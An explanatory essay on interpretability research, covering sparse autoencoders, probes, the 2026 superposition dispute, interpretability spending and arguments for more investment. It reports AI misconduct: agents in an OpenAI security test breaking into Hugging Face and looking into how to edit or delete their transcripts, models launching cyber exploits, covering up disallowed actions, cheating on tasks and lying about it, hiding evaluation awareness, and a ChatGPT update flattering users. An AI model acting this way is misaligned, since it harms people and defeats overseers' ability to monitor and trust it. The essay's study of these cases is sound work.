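# How much to invest in interpreting large neural networks, and whether current progress is adequate

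## What interpreting a network involves, and what would count as enough

Interpretability is research into what a trained neural network represents and computes internally. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are neural networks, and their developers can train, test and sell them without being able to explain how they arrive at a given answer. People in the field disagree about how much money, talent and computing power should go into finding such explanations, and about whether the work is moving fast enough. They disagree partly over evidence, but much of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by "understanding" and "enough".

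### Why a trained network is opaque

In ordinary software, a person wrote the rule behind each behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* of a food delivery app that lets a customer leave a tip because someone programmed it to. To train a neural network, developers instead choose an architecture, a body of data and a procedure that repeatedly compares the network's outputs with a target and adjusts its weights, or parameters, to reduce the error. These weights are the network's internal numbers. A large model has billions of them, none written by a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), notes that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

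Activations are the numbers the network produces while it processes a particular input. They change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. A developer can record all the activations, but a reader can't tell what a list of several thousand decimals means.

Researchers also can't safely infer a network's method from its results. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood what it was doing only in retrospect.

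### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Early researchers hoped to find one feature per neuron, which is a single unit whose activation is one number. This sometimes worked in image models, where some neurons responded to wheels and others to cars, and the car neuron took input from wheel neurons firing in the lower part of the picture. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable step like this. In Amodei's example from a language model, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin".

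Most neurons in language models looked far less tidy. Even in image models, one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread across many neurons. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so the concepts interfere with each other. Two neurons, for example, define a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. Three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart, but then each registers partly on the other two. With thousands of neurons, there are far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons, and any two interfere only slightly. The network can keep concepts apart as long as only a few are active at once. But each neuron takes part in many concepts, so a researcher can't tell from one neuron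 alone which concept is active.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes an activation *a* and converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, nearly all of them zero. From that list it rebuilds an approximation *â* of the original. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in f)

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes using many features at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Each entry in the long list has its own direction in activation space, and together these directions form a dictionary. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Afterwards a person, or another language model, reads the passages on which an entry is active and writes a label for it. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from one mid-sized commercial model, among them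 "genres of music that express discontent", and suspects that even a small model holds a billion or more concepts.

Sharkey and colleagues break reverse engineering into three steps: take the network apart, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. To use a probe, the researcher instead picks a concept in advance and trains a small classifier to detect it in the network's activations.

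Suppose a layer produced only three numbers per input, and that for some request they are (2, −1, 0.5). From examples labelled harmful and harmless, a researcher has fitted a probe with weights (1.5, −0.5, 2) and an offset of −3. The score is

(1.5 × 2) + (−0.5 × −1) + (2 × 0.5) − 3 = 1.5

and the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts it to a probability of about 0.82. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the request.

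A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change behaviour, using the same arithmetic. Subtracting half the probe's weights from the activation gives (1.25, −0.75, −0.5), which lowers the score to −1.75 and the probability to 0.15. Only an experiment can show whether the model then behaves differently. Sometimes the effect is obvious, as when Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

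Probes can mislead by finding something that correlates with a concept but may not be what the network uses. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) gives the example of an image model that contains a dog-head detector. The layer before it has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, but a probe trained on that layer will still seem to find a dog-head detector, because those parts predict a dog head so well.

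### The 2026 dispute over superposition

Superposition was the main reason for building sparse autoencoders, but in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish the idea, turned against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that the field misread its key evidence. In the circuit that introduced superposition, a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons and to be recovered later, but on re-examination, nothing later in the network recovers it. Cammarata thinks most neurons that look muddled have branched out, like one that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and ended up covering "do it yourself". He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He calls all this a working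 hypothesis.

Some support came from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron promotes the word "John" in response to both a question about the Gospels and a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so its effect is consistent even though the questions seem unrelated. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

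The replies have concerned model size and the inputs used for testing. Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), included a test that silences all but the most active neurons and measures how much the model's predictions suffer. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) adapted that test to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per word fragment fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, would like the neurons tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns new to the model, because an explanation's value lies in predicting new cases.

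Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. This view seems to fit the evidence so far best, though the exchange is only weeks old. If it holds, researchers could often skip the dictionary when they study neurons, but would still need a tool like it for the residual stream, where they commonly apply probes and steering vectors.

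### Reading what a model writes and reading what it computes

Black-box methods use only a model's outputs and actions, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. Ordinary testing is black-box, and so is reading a chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

People often treat a model's chain of thought as a view of its internal workings, with some reason. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, must pass any sufficiently long chain of reasoning through its written text, because the text serves as its working memory. Developers who train models with rewards mostly score the final answer, not the reasoning, so the reasoning may show an intention that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. The paper notes that the reasoning resembles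 activations in this respect.

But the written reasoning is not the whole computation, as OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* acknowledges, and the unwritten part may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the Anthropic team's plans, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Activations also cover the unwritten part. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text, and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its output. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model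 that can distinguish tests from real use may behave well only in tests.

### Four standards of adequacy

Someone who calls current understanding adequate, or hopeless, has a purpose in mind, and the purposes differ enormously in difficulty.

The most modest goal is to explain a particular incident. After a model does something unwanted, investigators want to know what it was computing at the time and what in its context triggered the behaviour. They need only explain one episode in one model, but the explanation must survive a check, such as removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Even this can be out of reach. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and that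 the agents had looked into how to edit or delete them. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the activations.

A second standard is that interpretability should raise the odds of catching a problem. Amodei's long-run hope is for a "brain scan" that would do this, with a high probability of finding deception, power-seeking and other faults. A tool can meet this standard even if it is wrong quite often. Suppose ordinary testing misses 20 out of 100 dangerous models and a probe misses half. If the two fail independently, only 10 dangerous models get past both. But if the probe misses the same 20 models that the tests missed, it adds nothing, however accurate it is on the others.

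Ruling a problem out is much harder. Olah writes that safety calls for claims like "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally deals in averages. Such a claim has to hold for every possible input, and testing can't establish that because it only estimates how often a model fails on inputs of a certain kind. For example, 3,000 independent trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 on inputs like those tested. Olah suggests that enumerating a complete set of features might make it possible to reason about all of a model's behaviour, though the essay describes this idea as vague and highly speculative.

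The remaining aim is to explain everything the model computes. This is called complete reverse engineering or, by its supporters, ambitious interpretability. It was long the main aim of Anthropic's team, which by Lindsey's account has moved substantially towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call their approach pragmatic interpretability. They use whatever partial knowledge helps with a concrete problem, and measure progress on proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones.

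The definition of understanding in Sharkey and colleagues' review covers nearly this whole range, because meeting either of two conditions is enough. A researcher understands a network if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or accomplish other practical goals.

The same result can meet one standard and fall short of another. A probe that catches 80 per cent of harmful requests is useful as an alarm but not as a guarantee. Explaining 99 per cent of a model's computation would be a major scientific achievement, but the mechanism for a rare deception could be in the remaining 1 per cent. Even a complete account might not be enough in practice. Amodei imagines having a catalogue of every concept and circuit and still asks "So what?", because someone would have to turn the catalogue into a way of finding faults. Some guarantees do not require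 a full account of the model. Olah notes that for a small enough circuit, claims about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning, though such claims cover far less than anyone wants to know about a whole model.

### Level, rate and what money changes

Discussions of "progress" tend to conflate three further questions. One is whether current understanding is sufficient. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for what other forms of oversight are losing.

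Whether understanding is growing fast enough also depends on how fast AI advances and how much interpretability is needed. In a 2025 essay, Amodei bet strongly that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On that timeline, interpretability could advance very well and still come too late. The need for it may also grow. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of leading models before release, many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If this continues, white-box methods would have to improve just to keep overall oversight at its current level.

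Marginal value is what one more researcher or dollar would add, given what developers and funders already spend. Amodei thinks it is high, urges rival companies to put more resources into interpretability, and tells academics that much of the work needs no huge computing budget. Poor understanding and slow progress do not by themselves show that he is right. More money can pay for people and computing time if the obstacle is labour, such as checking millions of candidate features. But if the obstacle is an idea nobody has had, doubling the staff may achieve little, and it might be better to spend on other safeguards or delay the most capable systems. The kind of work matters as well as the amount. Nanda and colleagues recommend that, "on the margin", more researchers who share their goals take the pragmatic approach. Someone could accept that recommendation while wanting the total budget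 to rise, fall or stay as it is.

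## What is spent on interpretability today

Nobody publishes a total for interpretability spending. The available evidence is a rough headcount, some funding announcements and one week of computing figures from Anthropic. These cover different periods and partly overlap, so adding them up would be misleading, but they are good enough to establish the order of magnitude.

### People

The most useful headcount comes from the 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, a survey of who is working on what. It estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on breaking models into circuits and testing what the parts do, which it lists under *Reverse engineering*, and another 30 to 60 work on *Other interpretability*, for a total of 130 to 260.

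The sum could be wrong in either direction. The second entry covers only work that "does not fall well into other categories", which implies that the reviewers count some interpretability researchers elsewhere. But the two entries also overlap. Both list Lee Sharkey and a paper on narrow AI by Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark. The names under *Other interpretability* include Dario Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so counting names would be a poor way to estimate working time. The reviewers don't explain in either entry how they arrived at its range. The top of each range is twice the bottom, so the ranges are probably best read as informed guesses.

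The sizes of interpretability teams would show much of what the leading laboratories spend, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't publish them. Anthropic's seven research teams list 231 posts, of which 35, or about 15 per cent, are from the interpretability team. This is weak evidence of spending, because a post can represent a week's work or a year's, and the people who train and sell models publish comparatively little.

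Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated, from a list of organisations, that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents. On that basis, interpretability would make up between a fifth and two fifths of the field. The true share could fall outside that range because the two estimates define the field differently. Still, interpretability seems to be one of the larger branches of a small field.

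A count of people from 2025 also leaves out the growing share of research that AI systems do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that the model does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Anthropic based this figure on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July work records, and used Claude both to study the tasks and to grade how automated they were. The figure doesn't measure interpretability separately. If the pattern is similar there, the same number of researchers can now run far more experiments, and some spending has shifted from wages to computing.

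### Company money

Goodfire is the clearest case of private investment in interpretability. It raised a $50 million Series A in April 2025 (Pillsbury, 2025), led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised a $150 million Series B led by B Capital (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026), at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Bloomberg puts the total raised at $209 million (Rebecca Torrence, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*), which leaves about $9 million from other funding.

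These are firm figures for money raised. They are a weaker guide to how much is spent on understanding language models, because investors expect a funding round to last for years. If Goodfire spread the Series B over two or three years, it would spend $50–75 million a year, some of it on work other than language model research. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a commercial platform for designing and monitoring models, and a scientific discovery programme that has found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model. Because Anthropic invested in Goodfire, anyone compiling a total could also count the same dollars twice, once at each company.

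On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its platform to analyse model internals. Its main job is to monitor and debug training runs and work on alignment. The work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz writes that this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

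The terms include no fee or staff number for Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two person-years of work. If Goodfire's team is about that size, the arrangement would add roughly 1 per cent to the shallow review's headcount. The access may matter more than the labour, since few outsiders have been able to study an unreleased model during training.

OpenAI had considered a much larger commitment. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to determine how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The price in the headline is more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more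 valuable otherwise. The talks show that a leading developer was willing to consider paying a great deal for interpretability expertise, but they don't count as spending on it.

### Foundations and governments

Philanthropic and public money is harder to count, because most programmes fund interpretability alongside other subjects. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety, several of which concerned model internals, and expected to spend about $40 million across all 21. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities, and interpretability was one of many subjects it covered. Even if all of this money had gone to interpretability, the total would have been about $60 million, or 40 per cent of Goodfire's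 Series B.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to adversarial attacks. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House also called for these subjects to have priority in the next national strategy for AI research. The plan attached no sum to either request, and such a plan cannot appropriate money, so it is evidence of official interest but not of spending.

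An earlier $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation is easier to count. It funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, which lets academics run experiments on the internals of large open models. University groups rarely own enough hardware to run such models, so paying for one shared system can open the work to many of them. But $9 million over several years is small even compared with Goodfire's first large funding round.

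### What the tools cost to build

Computing costs depend heavily on the kind of work. A researcher can train a probe on a few thousand examples in minutes. Training dictionaries for an entire model costs much more, partly because it takes far more data.

Suppose a model produces 5,000 numbers, called activations, at each layer for every word fragment it reads. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations take up 10 kilobytes per fragment. Training a sparse autoencoder may require billions of fragments, and saving one layer's activations for a billion of them takes 10 terabytes. Saving them for 60 layers takes 600 terabytes, and researchers often want to record several points within each layer.

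In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for interpreting its Gemma 3 family of open models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The company says the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters, at least 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

Google DeepMind didn't put a price on this. At about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical list price for cloud storage, 110 petabytes would cost about $2.2 million a month. Google's own costs are presumably lower, and a team can reduce storage by deleting activations after using them or recomputing them when needed, though recomputing takes more processing.

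The processing may well cost less than the storage. Google DeepMind reported that the first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, used more than 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That is roughly 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 44,000 hours to do them, which at $2.50 an hour comes to around $110,000. This estimate excludes salaries and could be off by a factor of a few, but it suggests that a company with Google's resources could produce many such releases using a small share of its chips, while the storage alone could be too expensive for a university group.

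Commercial models are larger than Gemma, and the cost of interpreting a model grows with its size. Goodfire lists a February 2026 publication on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, about 37 times the size of the largest Gemma 3.

### Anthropic's week of computing

The only recent figures from inside a leading laboratory come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic proposed that laboratories track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. It argued that computing power is worth tracking because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

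EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. IT之家 and a detailed Korean summary, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), report it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-led research. EconoTimes reports it as AI-led research's share of all research computing. Neither version separates out interpretability.

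Anthropic calls its estimate conservative. According to IT之家, the company left out work that improves both safety and capability, and the computing used for safety classifiers, which screen for harmful material. It also pointed out that safety research often needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so a share of computing is a poor measure of total effort.

The first of these exclusions matters a good deal for interpretability. Looking inside a model to find out why a training run went wrong may make the model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic's method would then leave that work out of the 6 per cent. Probes that screen live traffic might be excluded too, as a kind of safety classifier. Interpretability's share could therefore be more than 6 per cent. Park notes that, to check the allocation, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic defined its categories and to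 rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work. Anthropic says it will give embedded third-party evaluators access to internal data, which could make such a check possible.

A rough conversion into dollars is still possible. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. The 6 per cent applies only to the part used for research and development. If that part were half, safety research would be using about $1.2 billion of computing a year, and if it were a quarter, about $600 million. If a tenth of that went to interpretability, Anthropic would be spending $60–120 million a year on computing for it, possibly more than the field's largest start-up spends in total. But the one-tenth is purely an assumption, and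 the estimate changes in proportion to it.

No leading laboratory publishes its interpretability payroll, the amount of computing its interpretability team uses, or the cost of running interpretability tools on live products. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far OpenAI and Google have answered Amodei's appeal to invest more, or how much Anthropic spends.

### Set beside the rest of AI

Assuming an average cost of $500,000 a year per full-time equivalent, including overheads, 130 to 260 full-time equivalents cost $65–130 million a year. Academics cost much less than this average, and senior staff at leading laboratories cost much more. The comparison with the industry below assumes AI capital spending of $1 trillion a year on data centres, chips and similar assets, a round number chosen to give the scale.

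| Interpretability | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, $65–130 million a year (assumed cost) | AI capital spending, $1 trillion a year (assumed) | 0.007–0.013%, or $1 for every $7,700–15,400 |
| Goodfire's total funding, $209 million | AI capital spending, $1 trillion a year (assumed) | 0.02%, or $1 for every $4,800 |
| Goodfire's total funding, $209 million | Anthropic's computing, about $40 billion a year | 0.5%, or about two days of spending |

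Interpretability's share of capital spending would be small even if the inputs contained large errors. If its true cost were $1 billion a year, including all the laboratories' computing, it would equal 0.1 per cent of capital spending. It would have to cost $10 billion to reach 1 per cent. If capital spending were half the assumed figure, the percentages in the first two rows would double but stay below 0.05 per cent.

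Capital spending is a somewhat unfair comparison, though, because it buys equipment that lasts for years, and much of that equipment serves companies that don't build frontier models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A frontier developer's research budget would be a better comparison, because managers choose between interpretability and other work when they allocate it. Interpretability's share of that budget is probably much higher than 0.01 per cent, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it. None of these ratios can show whether more money would help.

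The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, by Josh You's figures, and its annual rate of spending is now about 92 times that. Goodfire's $209 million would have covered nearly half of the 2023 bill. Anthropic's computing budget is growing about fourfold a year, so an interpretability budget that doubled every year would still halve relative to it each year.

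## The case for much greater investment

Two of the most vocal advocates of spending far more on interpretability, Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagree about much else. Amodei runs a company that builds frontier AI models, and he thinks researchers may soon be able to understand how such models work internally. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects companies like Amodei's to get everyone killed, and he thinks the science of interpreting models has hardly begun.

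### Amodei's four premises

Amodei's essay of April 2025 is the best-known statement of the case. Its reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Many of the risks of AI come from opacity, because developers who can't see how a model works can't predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.
2. A model's outward behaviour is weak evidence about whether it is deceptive.
3. Recent advances make it plausible that researchers will learn to diagnose a model's faults from the inside.
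4. Very capable AI may arrive before they do.

Amodei concludes that interpretability research is worth speeding up now. He thinks it can help even if it doesn't fully succeed, because each advance makes it a little easier to find what is wrong with a model.

Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues ends its makers didn't intend, is only one of the problems he traces to opacity. Developers also struggle to stop people from tricking models into giving dangerous help, because they can find these tricks, called jailbreaks, only by trial. If they could see inside the models, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and learn what dangerous knowledge a model holds. Lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain. And if people come to suspect that an AI system can suffer, they can't rely on its own reports, since its developers may have accidentally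 trained it to pretend to be fine. Some of these problems depend on interpretability more than others. A lender can use a simpler model, but it is hard to think of another good way to check an AI's account of its own welfare.

Amodei says that asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be worth something, but a deceptive model may lie. Training adds to the difficulty, because rewarding good behaviour may produce a model that is good or one that has learned to look good, and both may give the same answers. Amodei therefore wants developers to align models with ordinary training and use interpretability as a hidden test of the result. He warns them not to train production models directly on what the tools find. He would also limit how often they consult the tools during a training run, because each change they make in response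 lets a little information about the test into training.

Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of dangerous deception or power-seeking arising naturally, and that interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". Critics answered that released models were already cheating on tasks and lying to users about it, which Amodei had classed as more degenerate than dangerous. The evidence from behaviour has since become much stronger. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. In the Hugging Face break-in, investigators worked out a great deal from transcripts alone. People have therefore needed interpretability less than Amodei expected to establish that models misbehave, but they may need it more to establish why, because Lindsey says these investigations often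 depend on what the model was "thinking". Models' written reasoning may be getting less useful for this. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Amodei supported the claim that success is plausible by citing the millions of features and the first circuits that Anthropic had found, and an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teams needed the tools. Much of the other evidence came from Anthropic's programme to reverse-engineer models completely, which it has since scaled back.

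### What Amodei asks for

Amodei first appeals to researchers and their employers. He writes that Anthropic is "doubling down" on interpretability, with the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and he urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do more. He also makes a commercial argument to rivals who aren't persuaded by safety. Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that pay for explanations, and he says competitors who don't want that to happen should invest too.

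He thinks the subject suits academics because it resembles basic science, and especially neuroscientists, because collecting data from artificial networks is much easier than collecting it from brains. But he worries about cultural resistance in universities, citing reports that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had rejected a popular interpretability workshop for reasons that looked like pretexts. If the reports are right, grants alone will not be enough to support academic work.

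Amodei wants governments to adopt transparency rules and export controls. He opposes legally requiring companies to scan their models for now, because the technique is too immature for anyone to say what the law should require. Instead, he wants companies to have to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. A disclosure rule would be cheap and might fill some of the gaps in the spending figures, though a company that does almost nothing could still comply by reporting that truthfully.

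Amodei favours export controls that would keep advanced chips from China because he wants democracies to stay ahead, and he argues that the controls could also give interpretability research more time. If the United States and its allies had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without controls, he expects the United States and China to build such systems at about the same time, with no room for either to slow down.

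Even on Amodei's own dates, the time is tight. Suppose very capable AI came in 2027 and a reliable scan in 2030, the early end of the range he bet on. A two-year lead would still leave a one-year gap, so it would be enough only if the research also sped up. Competition at home could also use up the lead, because chip controls hold back Chinese laboratories but don't stop OpenAI and Google from racing each other. Amodei conceded this in a footnote, where he compared slowing companies in democratic countries to stopping a freight train with a toe.

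### Objections to the essay

Amodei begins from the view that people can steer AI progress but cannot stop it, and a footnote briefly gives AI's enormous economic value as the reason. Critics objected that he offered no argument for this view and that it suits him, because if AI is coming regardless, a company that helps to build it bears less of the blame, and a pause is dismissed before anyone has argued against it. One reply was that a convenient belief can still be sincere, and that other people have argued against a pause at length.

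Amodei's proposals are less fatalistic than his opening. One of them, spending a lead, means slowing down, as some readers noticed with approval. He also thought that truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown among companies "just barely possible".

The case for investment depends only partly on whether anyone can stop AI. If governments could halt frontier development, that might reduce the risk more than any research budget could, and interpretability would no longer be the obvious priority. But researchers would also have more time to use the money. Yudkowsky has said he would shut down the large computing clusters if he had the power, and he still supports spending heavily on interpretability.

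Amodei has a commercial interest in interpretability. His essay includes a recruiting notice for Anthropic's interpretability team and mentions the company's investments in interpretability start-ups. That interest doesn't make his premises false, and if rivals took his advice, Anthropic would lose some of the advantage he hopes for. A more serious worry is that understanding models will help developers make them more capable. Some people had long predicted this, and the essay's passage on commercial advantage gave them some support. If they are right, a donor who funds interpretability as safety work may also be funding a faster race among developers.

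Another critic thought Amodei had the wrong goal, because he wants to improve today's alignment methods, which the critic believed won't work on the far more powerful agents that companies plan to build. Others thought this was possible but far from clear.

### Goodfire's grounds for optimism

Amodei says fairly little about why neural networks should be understandable. Eric Ho, the head of Goodfire, takes up this question in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). He starts with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users extravagantly and urge them into impulsive acts. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the company learned how bad the problem was from its users. Ho argues that with good debugging tools, staff might have traced the testers' unease to a particular change in the model. That may be true, but OpenAI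 could also have held the update back based on the testers' concerns alone.

Ho's main evidence is that researchers keep finding order inside models. Goodfire can recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Other researchers found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. On a helix that makes one full turn every ten numbers, a number's angle gives its last digit. A model can add 7 to 5 by turning the 5 through seven-tenths of a circle, which brings it to 2, the last digit of 12. These findings are striking, but researchers publish the patterns they find and not their failed attempts to find them, so a list of successes reveals little about how much of a model is this orderly.

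He also expects the work to scale, because sparse autoencoders and automatic labelling need little human effort, so researchers can cover more of a model by using more computing power. Goodfire already uses AI agents for some of its own research. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers by Ho's guess, which is towards the low end of the shallow review's range. He points out that image recognition and language processing also began as academic curiosities, and that they changed the world within a few years once people scaled them up.

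That precedent is weaker than it looks. Researchers in image recognition could count how many pictures a program labelled correctly, so they knew at once whether a bigger model was better. Interpretability has no such agreed score, so a team could produce ten times as many explanations without knowing whether they were any good. Ho partly answers this problem by pointing out that scientific models learn from data about the physical world, so researchers can compare what they find inside them with facts that biologists already know.

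Ho also argues that neural networks should be easier to study than living things. Biologists have learned a great deal despite poor measurements and limited experiments, whereas people who study a neural network can record every number in it and repeat any experiment as often as their computing budget allows. He grants that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ever be explained, but he wants "radically more investment, energy, and talent" in the field. He sells interpretability for a living, so his stake is even more direct than Amodei's.

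### Yudkowsky's pessimistic route

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw nearly the opposite lesson from biology. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than those researchers know about their AIs, even though brains are far harder to access. They attribute this partly to the older sciences having had more time and funding, but they also take it as a sign that interpretability is hard. We can't tell from the comparison how much each explanation contributes, which matters to a funder because more money should help if the field has lacked funding, but may achieve little if the main obstacle is the difficulty of the problem.

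Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they say they didn't calculate the figure. They also guess that the field would have to advance between 50-fold and 5,000-fold before it could deal with the big problems in AI.

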